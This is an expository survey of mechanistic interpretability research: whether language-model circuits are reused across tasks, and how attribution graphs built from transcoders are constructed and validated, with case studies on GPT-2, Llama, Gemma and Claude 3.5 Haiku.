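The induction head is the simplest candidate for a general subroutine in pretrained models. Suppose a text mentions Anna Lindqvist and later uses the name Anna again. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token that came before it, so the position of "Lindqvist" records that "Anna" preceded it. At the second "Anna", the induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies the token there, which raises the score of "Lindqvist" as the next token.

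The induction mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. One of its two heads also passes an intermediate result to the other, as the parts of a subroutine should. But nobody disputes that models reuse induction heads, and this reuse is little evidence about whether they reuse steps with more specific content. Finding a longer chain of heads at work in two tasks that look different would be more informative.

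Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for such a chain in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 Medium on two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes text such as "Maria and Tom went to the market. Tom handed a coin to". Earlier work had traced the circuit for this task in a smaller GPT-2. The second task, Colored Objects, lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

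The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to another while keeping everything else fixed. In the IOI task, they found a chain of three steps:

1. Induction heads and similar heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "Tom".
3. Mover heads, which copy whatever they attend to, copy the remaining name, "Maria".

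A "negative mover" head also lowers the score of "Tom" directly. In Colored Objects, the first and third steps use largely the same heads, which detect that "pencil" occurs twice and copy "blue". The second step instead uses content-gatherer heads, which collect information from the question and steer the mover heads towards the right colour, whereas the inhibition heads steered them away from the wrong name.

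The 2% of heads that mattered most in each task make up 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both circuits. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover belong only to one circuit, and three content gatherers belong only to the other. By contrast, the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to decide whether one number is greater than another shares almost no heads with its IOI circuit. The 78% figure covers only attention heads, because the researchers let the MLP blocks recompute freely in all their patches.

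GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads are part of a general mechanism for choosing between candidates, they should work here too once they attend to the two wrong colours. To test this, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to those colours.

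| Heads that the researchers redirected | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong to direct the heads' attention. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it to wrong answers was bound to help. The mover heads, which the researchers did not alter, provide better evidence. After the researchers redirected the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works in much the same way in a task with different words and a different structure.

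The model can still use this connection, but normally doesn't in this task. Disrupting the inhibition heads in ordinary Colored Objects prompts even slightly improved the answers. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns is not yet available when the inhibition heads run. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If they are right, this would be another case where the fixed order of layers keeps a model from using a part it already has.

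Lan, Torr and Barez reported in 2024 that related tasks in which a model continues a sequence also rely on a shared sub-circuit. Both this study and the work on GPT-2 compared tasks that researchers expected to be similar, so neither shows how much two unrelated tasks would share.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested this with tasks that have much less in common: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with up to four billion parameters.

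Patching every part of every model separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the results with gradients. For each prompt, they made an altered version with a different answer. A part's score is the difference in its activity between the two versions, multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to that activity. They calculated the sensitivity in two ways, called EAP-IG and RelP. The circuit for a prompt is the 10% of parts with the highest scores, and the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits form the task's circuit.

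In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a prompt's circuit contains 70 of the model's 700 heads and MLP blocks. If 62 of those 70 are also in the task's circuit, the prompt's consistency, which Li and Subramani call "reuse", is about 89%. If removing a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 58 points on average, the specificity gap is two points.

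| Parts that make up the circuit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole components recur from prompt to prompt, but removing a task's own components harms it hardly more than removing another task's. Neurons matter much more to their own task, but the important ones mostly change from one prompt to the next. Both findings held when activity was replaced with its average instead of zero.

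Circuits found with EAP-IG for pairs of different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. By the same measure, GPT-2's circuits for IOI and Colored Objects have an overlap of 0.78. These figures cannot be compared precisely, because they come from different models and methods and Merullo and colleagues compared only heads. But an overlap of more than half is evidently common between tasks that share no obvious step, so a high overlap is not evidence of a shared algorithm without a suitable baseline.

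Some of this overlap was hard to avoid because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks and EAP-IG gives them very high scores. Each prompt's circuit in this model has 24 components, and in most tasks nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22. Llama and Qwen have many more heads and their circuits overlap less, but their specificity gaps under EAP-IG are also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

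The size of the intervention may explain why. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt's circuit averages between 17 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. A model without most of its MLP blocks is likely to fail at almost any task, and if accuracy falls close to chance whichever circuit is removed, no gap can appear. When circuits contained only 1% of components, the smallest size tested, removing the addition circuit harmed addition more than other tasks in most models. The test may therefore miss task-specific components when it removes them along with many general ones.

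Addition also stood out when the researchers divided the circuits. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components in both circuits from those in only one, this time using only components that occurred for every prompt. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to a task usually hurt that task no more than the others. But removing those exclusive to addition cut the model's accuracy on sums by 95% and its accuracy on the other tasks by only 25%. Addition therefore seems to have its own mechanism, even at the level of whole components.

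### How the choice of parts changes the answer

The low overlap between neuron circuits needs to be interpreted as carefully as the high overlap between component circuits. It is close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks, with the two sets of exam questions as the main exception, but the circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for ARC Challenge contains about 170 neurons and the one for CopyColors nearly 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron in the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.025. The measure could therefore miss a small subroutine that both tasks use to choose an answer letter.

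Li and Subramani tested whether features in Gemma 2 2B combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. The features came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. Features were hardly more consistent than neurons, with average reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4%, while reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap for features was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, about the same as for neurons, but the feature circuits were a tenth of the size. Addition was again unusual, with reuse rising from 4% for neurons to 41% for features.

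The IOI results suggest a reason for the low consistency. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's most important features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

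A subroutine would produce roughly this pattern. A program that looks up state capitals runs the same code for Texas and California, but on different values. If features mostly represent values, a model that always followed the same procedure would still activate different features for different names or states. Low reuse of features is therefore weak evidence against a shared procedure. Similarly, an MLP block that appears in every circuit might contain one general procedure or thousands of separate associations.

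Circuit overlap also depends on the scoring method. EAP-IG and RelP produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23 on average for components and 0.16 for neurons. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56). The methods disagree partly because EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks. The broad contrast between components and neurons holds under either method, but a claim that a particular head belongs to a task's circuit should probably rest on a direct intervention on that head.

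Mondorf and colleagues had the same problem in their small model. Circuits found by replacing activity with zero differed noticeably from those found by replacing it with an average, even where both reproduced the model's behaviour. Their masks also don't guarantee that a circuit is complete, so a task's circuit may lack a part that the task uses.

### General infrastructure or reusable operations

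In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Li and Subramani consider two explanations for this sharing. The shared components may be general infrastructure that every task needs, which stores knowledge, turns tokens into a useful form or keeps track of positions. Alternatively, training may have produced reusable operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, that the model applies in many tasks and that help it generalise.

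Of the 17 components, 14 are MLP blocks. MLP blocks can hold many unrelated associations, so their presence in all six circuits is weak evidence for either explanation. The other three are attention heads, which are easier to examine. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern when a head has nothing to contribute. If this head does anything useful, it looks like infrastructure.

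Another, head 18 in layer 15, is a more promising candidate for a subroutine. It sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the words that matter for the task. In addition, 34% goes to the digits, compared with 47% to the names in IOI and 47% to the truth values in logical expressions. The third head divides its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These figures come from 16 prompts per task and show only where the heads attend, not what they pass on or whether later parts of the model use it in the same way.

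An experiment on head 18 could separate the two explanations. The first step would be to remove the head in tasks that require picking an item from the prompt and in equally difficult tasks that require only stored knowledge. Removal should hurt performance on both kinds of task if the head is infrastructure, but mainly on the first kind if it performs retrieval. The second step would be to redirect the head's attention from one candidate to another, as Merullo and colleagues did with the inhibition heads. If the head retrieves items for later parts of the model to use, the answer should change to the other name in IOI and to the other object's colour in CopyColors. Finally, copying the head's output for a word from one task into another could test whether both tasks use the same format.

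The six tasks were not designed for this purpose. A better set would contain several groups of tasks, where the tasks in each group share one known step, as the string operations do.

Several studies from 2026 carry out parts of such a test. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) selects heads by their outputs rather than by their effect on the answer. On average, 73% of the "lexical task heads" for a task were the same in two styles of prompt, and they produced the same outputs in both. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. These heads were fairly consistent across prompts and fairly specific to tasks, which suggests that the dilemma in Li and Subramani's data comes partly from ranking components by importance alone. In the same study, though, a head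 that recurred in different tasks often produced a different output in each.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether heads found in one task matter in another. They gave the small model Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and recorded how its preference between two answer words changed with the number of Bs. Using "yes" and "no" as the answer words, they chose the eight heads that best accounted for this change. In the second task, the model read 16 reports in ordinary language, such as "the item is not closed", and had to decide whether more of them supported one state than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers.

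This could mean that the heads weigh evidence in both tasks. But both tasks also require a "yes" or "no" answer, so the heads might only help to choose between those two words. Repeating the second task with the names of the two states as answers would help to separate these possibilities. In the letter-string task, heads chosen for one arrangement of the letters sometimes reproduced the effect well in another arrangement and sometimes made the match worse than no intervention at all. This gives some reason for caution, because a subroutine for comparing quantities should not depend so heavily on their order.

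A stricter test keeps the information in the prompt fixed and changes only the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about whether A connects to B, B to C, and A to C, then asked either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether A connects to C directly. The researchers slightly changed the output of one head and measured the response later in the model. In the smallest model, the same change to the first head affected the third head more than twice as much in the direct-connection task as in the path task.

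They then changed the task inside Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B by adding a vector, representing the difference between "read fact 1" and "read fact 2", to an early layer. The models switched to the second fact, although the prompt still specified the first. Two heads that had responded mainly to the first fact now responded to the second.

A subroutine with an adjustable input would do this. A single operation, "read the fact that the task requires", could serve both tasks, with the early layers supplying the choice of fact. The changes in how heads affect one another fit this explanation less easily, because a fixed operation should pass on its result in the same way each time. Mohapatra and Bassett measured these changes by predicting a later head's response from an earlier head's. Using a relationship measured for the current task, rather than an average over both tasks, reduced the prediction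 error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The connection between the two heads therefore depended heavily on the task in Gemma and hardly at all in Qwen.

If shared parts do the same job, a model should also do better on tasks in which it uses them. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* by giving models the same sums in digits and in words. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The researchers identified the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most in each format, then compared those for the word formats with those for digits.

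The overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, the same ranking as the accuracies. These overlaps are small but well above the roughly 0.005 expected from two random selections of 1%. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), though the trend for Italian was not statistically significant.

The same relationship held for individual sums. When a model barely used its digit neurons on a sum written in words, its answer was almost always wrong. When it did use them, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. This would be expected if the neurons carry out a necessary step and other steps, such as reading the number words, can also go wrong. But De Varda and colleagues can't say what the neurons compute. The same pattern could appear even if the neurons only represent the numbers, because a model that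 fails to understand "quarantaquattro" may neither use them nor find the answer.

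## How an attribution graph is built and how far it can be trusted

An attribution graph uses features, not whole components, as the parts of a circuit. For one prompt, it shows how the active features raise or lower each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features belong to an approximate copy of the model, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model until researchers test it on that model.

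### Replacing the MLP blocks

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP block using features, only a few of which are active at a time. An ordinary transcoder's features reproduce the MLP output of one layer. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are:

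a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

The matrix W_enc(ℓ), the encoder, contains one vector per feature, which determines what the feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

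The decoder matrices W_dec determine what each feature adds at each layer. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps active features few enough for people to study.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on average and an error of 21.7%.

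The replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, so errors can accumulate. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

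*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matching the original on 98.7% of tokens. That result comes from prompts for the paper's own tasks, and it isn't comparable to the lower figure above because agreement depends heavily on how predictable the text is. For example, in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a reasoning model and its base model already agreed 60.8% of the time on ordinary tokens, without any transcoder.

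### From the copy to a graph

To fit the replacement model to a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the real MLP output, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

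With attention fixed, each head just transforms vectors and moves them between positions in set proportions. The effect of one feature on the input to another is therefore linear, and the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) is the sum over all direct routes from the source's output to the target's encoder, which can pass through the residual stream and attention heads but not through other features. Input tokens and error terms are also nodes with outgoing edges, and the possible next tokens are the final nodes. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and JumpReLU then applies the threshold to that total.

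In this invented example, the target is a feature that raises the score of "Austin". It has a threshold of 1.5 and three inputs.

| Source feature | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Say Houston | 2 | −0.35 | −0.7 |
| Total input | | | +2.5 |

The total is above the threshold, so the target is active at 2.5. Without the Texas feature the total would be 0.5, and without "say a capital" it would be 1.3, so the two features cooperate here, and the target needs both. To find out whether they belong to separate cooperating mechanisms, we have to trace their inputs back, perhaps to "Dallas" for one and the word "capital" for the other. "Say Houston" competes with them by suppressing the target. Without it the total would be 3.2, and the Texas feature alone would be enough to activate the target.

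The example also shows how a graph can miss suppression. If "say Houston" were three times as active, its edge would be −2.1 and the total only 1.1. The target would be inactive and disappear from the graph, along with the edge that suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph, but only if they already suspect it matters. They found some of these features by comparing pairs of similar prompts.

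### Pruning and grouping by hand

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. In the example, Texas gets 51% of the influence on the target, "say a capital" 31% and "say Houston" 18%. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the strength of the path. If A is the matrix of shares, the total over paths of every length is:

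B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default kept 55 nodes. A less severe setting kept 236 and raised the completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph that researchers can examine, not from error terms or pruned nodes.

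The researchers then group the remaining features by hand into "supernodes". For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers combine them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried clustering features automatically but found no method that suited every graph. A published diagram therefore depends partly on what its makers consider relevant, and it usually leaves out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

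### Testing the graph on the original model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model. They calculate the altered MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold them at those values, and let the model run normally from the end of the range, usually with attention still fixed. If the graph is right, later features and outputs should change as it predicts.

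Part of this result is almost guaranteed. In the example above, reversing the sign of the Texas activation changes the total input of "say Austin" from 2.5 to −1.5. The intervention involves nearly the same calculation as the graph, so a drop in "say Austin" is weak evidence that the model uses that feature. If a graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C raising a word's score, the informative results of suppressing A are the effects on C and on the word. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important evidence.

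*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a graph primarily explains the substitute model. It compares the substitute to a laboratory animal and the original model to the organism researchers want to understand. It also grants that swapping Texas for California changed the original model's answer. A poor substitute would tend to predict effects that the original does not show.

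The interventions are still rather blunt. Suppressing a group of features often means setting them to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also try several ranges of layers and normally use the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to obtain. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

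Broader tests give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. Influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect, though the nearly guaranteed direct effects may account for some of this. They also made the same changes in the original and in the local replacement model. The two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further with each additional layer, with their directions staying related over more layers than their sizes. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test even though they matched the original's next token more often, so predicting the output better doesn't necessarily mean reproducing the mechanism more closely.

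### What a graph leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. These cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

Attention causes many of the failures. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the end of the text, but not why the attention heads attended to that word, because it treats the attention pattern as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified B as the right answer.

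Error nodes also limit what a graph can explain. They affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious code, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal began.

### Why one graph cannot show reuse

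A graph for the Dallas question can show that the model reached Austin through Texas, but because it covers only one task, it can't show whether the Texas part would also help name the state's governor. One would need to find the same feature in the graph for the governor question, and check that it receives similar input and passes on the state there too. Its presence alone would not be enough, because it could be active for a different reason. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with Dallas and Austin but could be important in another prompt.

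Sharing can also be hard to see. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, two graphs can contain different features that belong to the same mechanism. Grouping features by hand hides the problem, because boxes labelled "Texas" in two graphs may contain different features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of sharing they find as a lower bound.

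The cross-layer design can cause the opposite mistake. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but one node may stand for several copies of a computation in the original model. A reader of the graph could therefore misjudge whether the model reuses a part or stores a second copy, which is the question that the experiments on two-step questions raised.

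Weights that hold for all prompts would be better evidence of a general mechanism. In the example, the edge of +2.0 depends on how active Texas is. If the two features are at the same position and attention plays no part, the weight of 0.5 is the same in every prompt. It is the dot product of two vectors:

V(s→t) = (sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target) · (the target's encoder vector)

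These global weights contain interference because millions of features overlap in the residual stream. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, but that weight has no effect. In a sample from the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights (beyond the 99.9999th percentile) joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

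Ameisen and colleagues reduce this noise by taking into account how often the features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) × average of a(s)·a(t) ÷ average of a(t)

This adjustment multiplies the weight by the source's average activation, where tokens count more if the target is strongly active on them. For a feature that promotes names of games, it made many more of the top connections make sense. But very small weights sometimes rose to the top because the features were often active together. The adjustment also misses suppression. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the product a(s)·a(t) is always zero, and so is the adjusted weight. Connections through attention are missing too, because they change with the attention pattern. The researchers found most global connections difficult to understand, except within a narrow subject such as addition.

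### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention patterns four months later. An attention head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each position it can look at, the key. The result is a score for each position. If features make up both vectors, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

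score = sum over all pairs i, j of a(i) · b(j) · (v(i) · W_QK · v(j)) + bias and error terms

Here a(i) and b(j) are the activations of features at the query and key positions, v(i) and v(j) are their vectors, and W_QK is one of the head's matrices. Sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge to find which heads to examine.

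For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only where these heads calculate their attention scores, made Haiku predict common aunt names instead. The researchers had to suppress the features in 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because later heads compensated for the changed ones. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Error nodes hid much of how the model determined which answer was correct.

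Two transcoder features in distant layers can be connected by too many chains of attention heads to calculate each chain's share of the effect. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. As a result, effects through MLP blocks, which were linear in the old graphs, are not linear in the new ones, and the edges may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt studied. Positions compete for a head's attention, so it also matters why the head did not attend to other positions. The method can't yet pick out the important cases automatically.

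In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Attention is high when a query and a key align in one of these parts.

### Open tools and automatic descriptions

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation, and Anthropic did not release its code for doing so. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work, and that one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library for this training with their paper *CLT-Forge*. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B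 in 17 hours on eight H100s.

Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the output traces back to words in the prompt, while the rest starts at error nodes. Training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable results, so the library still trains for low reconstruction error. Its graphs still treat attention patterns as fixed.

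Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate grouping and labelling in *ADAG*, criticising earlier work for ad hoc human interpretation. (This is Aryaman Arora, not the Arora of the skill-graph theory.) They calculate how much each word of the prompt contributes to a unit's activity, and how much the unit contributes to each likely next word. These contributions make up the unit's profile, and units with similar profiles across many prompts form a group. One language model describes the group, and another tries to predict its profile from the description alone.

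They tested this on questions like the Dallas one in Llama 3.1 8B. Human and automatic descriptions predicted the profiles of a group's inputs about equally well, with average correlations of 0.779 and 0.774. Automatic descriptions were better at predicting the profiles of its effects on the output, at 0.812 compared with 0.648 for human ones. People still had to choose the number of groups. Because the groups cover many prompts, they are more useful for studying reuse than boxes drawn for a single graph, though the prompts all asked the same kind of question.

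A good description of a feature doesn't prove that the network uses it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, citing sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones in several evaluations even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### Whether transcoders are needed, and whether they are faithful

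The units in *ADAG* are the model's own MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues chose them because of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which they say found that circuits of neurons are about as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. That paper also found a two-step circuit for state capitals in Llama very similar to the one in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues had reported that transcoders did much better than neurons on all their measures, but their baseline set weakly active neurons to zero, whereas the newer work selects neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

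If neurons work well enough as the units of the graph, there is no need for a substitute model that might not match the original. But Li and Subramani found that sparse circuits for different prompts can use different neurons. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. The method in *ADAG* relies on a linear approximation for each prompt and ignores how features affect attention patterns, so it keeps some of the weaknesses of attribution graphs.

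*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further, arguing that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It distinguishes between reconstructing each MLP output and replacing the whole model. The transcoders it tested fell between two neuron-based variants in reconstruction error, but changed the model's predictions substantially more than any neuron-based variant did. The comparison may favour neurons somewhat, because the corrections added to them were trained partly to match the original model's predictions, which Ameisen and colleagues' training does not do.

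*Transcoder Adapters* also shows that close reconstruction is not enough. It trains sparse features to imitate the changes that reasoning training made to a model's MLP blocks. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the internal activity stayed close to the target model's, but replacing only some of the target's layers made the predictions much worse, because the sparse layers did not work well with the original ones.

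A more direct test uses a network whose true features are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained ordinary transcoders and sparse autoencoders on such a network and compared the vectors they learned with the features' true output vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for transcoders and 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, so transcoders recovered the features better, though far from perfectly. The test did not include the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use.

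## What attribution graphs show about shared, cooperating and competing mechanisms

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers factual questions, gives opposites in several languages, writes couplets and responds to unfamiliar names. Their best-known case, the Dallas question, is good evidence of two-step reasoning but weak evidence of reuse, because all its prompts ask for a capital. Better evidence of reuse comes from features found on one prompt that had the expected effect in another language or on another question. Almost every graph also contained several paths, some supporting the answer and some opposing it.

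### Two steps and a shortcut to Austin

The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two branches. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which raise the scores of capital cities in general. Both branches activate "say Austin" features, and each also raises the score of "Austin" directly.

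Lindsey and colleagues checked the branches by suppressing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. The Dallas branch therefore supplies the place, and the "say a capital" branch supplies the kind of answer.

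To change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland. So the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, and the second step works with states other than Texas. Features for things other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because they fit the mechanism less well.

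This case passes the swap test, but experiments on a single task can't show reuse, and neither can finding the same pattern in other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that two-step circuits in the much smaller Gemma-2 2B look similar to Claude's, which suggests only that the two-step route isn't unique to Haiku.

The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to Austin features, bypassing the Texas features. This shortcut could be a memorised link or a looser association between Dallas and places in Texas. It normally cooperates with the route through Texas, but the swap made the two routes compete. The model answered Sacramento after the swap, even though the Dallas features were presumably still active and still promoting Austin. This gives only a rough idea of the shortcut's importance, because the researchers chose how strongly to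 activate the California features, and the shortcut could matter more in an ordinary run.

### Opposites in three languages

Haiku can complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same features appear in the middle of all three graphs. Some represent smallness, others represent the request for an opposite, and together they activate features for largeness. Separate features track the language, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and select the word for "large" in that language.

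Lindsey and colleagues replaced each of these three ingredients in turn:

| Features they replaced | Replacement | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Small | Hot features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

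The first two replacements came from English prompts but also had the right effect in French and Chinese. This is close to the demanding test of copying a part's activity from one task into another. The first replacement also changed the operation, which matters because giving opposites in three languages could be considered a single task. It left the features for "small" unchanged, and Haiku gave a synonym instead of an opposite. The same representation of "small" can therefore serve two operations, and the operation for opposites also works on "hot".

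The synonym features had to be six times as active as on their original prompt, and at that strength they may have effects they never have in normal use. Still, they began to change the answer at about four times their original activity in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share the operation. The graphs also don't explain how the features for opposites lead from "small" to "large". These features seem to change which tokens attention heads attend to, and the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed.

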